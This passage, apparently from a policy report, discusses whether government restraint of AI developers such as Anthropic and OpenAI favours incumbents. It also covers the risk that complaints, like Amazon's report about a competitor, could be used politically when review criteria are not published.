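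So far the cases only partly support this criticism. The two companies that officials are known to have restrained, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the largest, and open-weight developers are exempt. Incumbents may gain an advantage later, for example if customers start to insist on government-reviewed models. Small developers of closed models are the most exposed, since they could be subject to rules they haven't seen.

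Political misuse is harder to rule out. Amazon's report to officials was enough to take a competitor's product off the market. Amazon had little to gain, because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its own cloud service, but a company with more to gain could make a similar complaint. Protect Democracy argued that without published criteria the public can't tell a security decision from favouritism. The administration's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June is an example. There are reasonable security explanations for it, but the administration has not published the evidence needed to check them.
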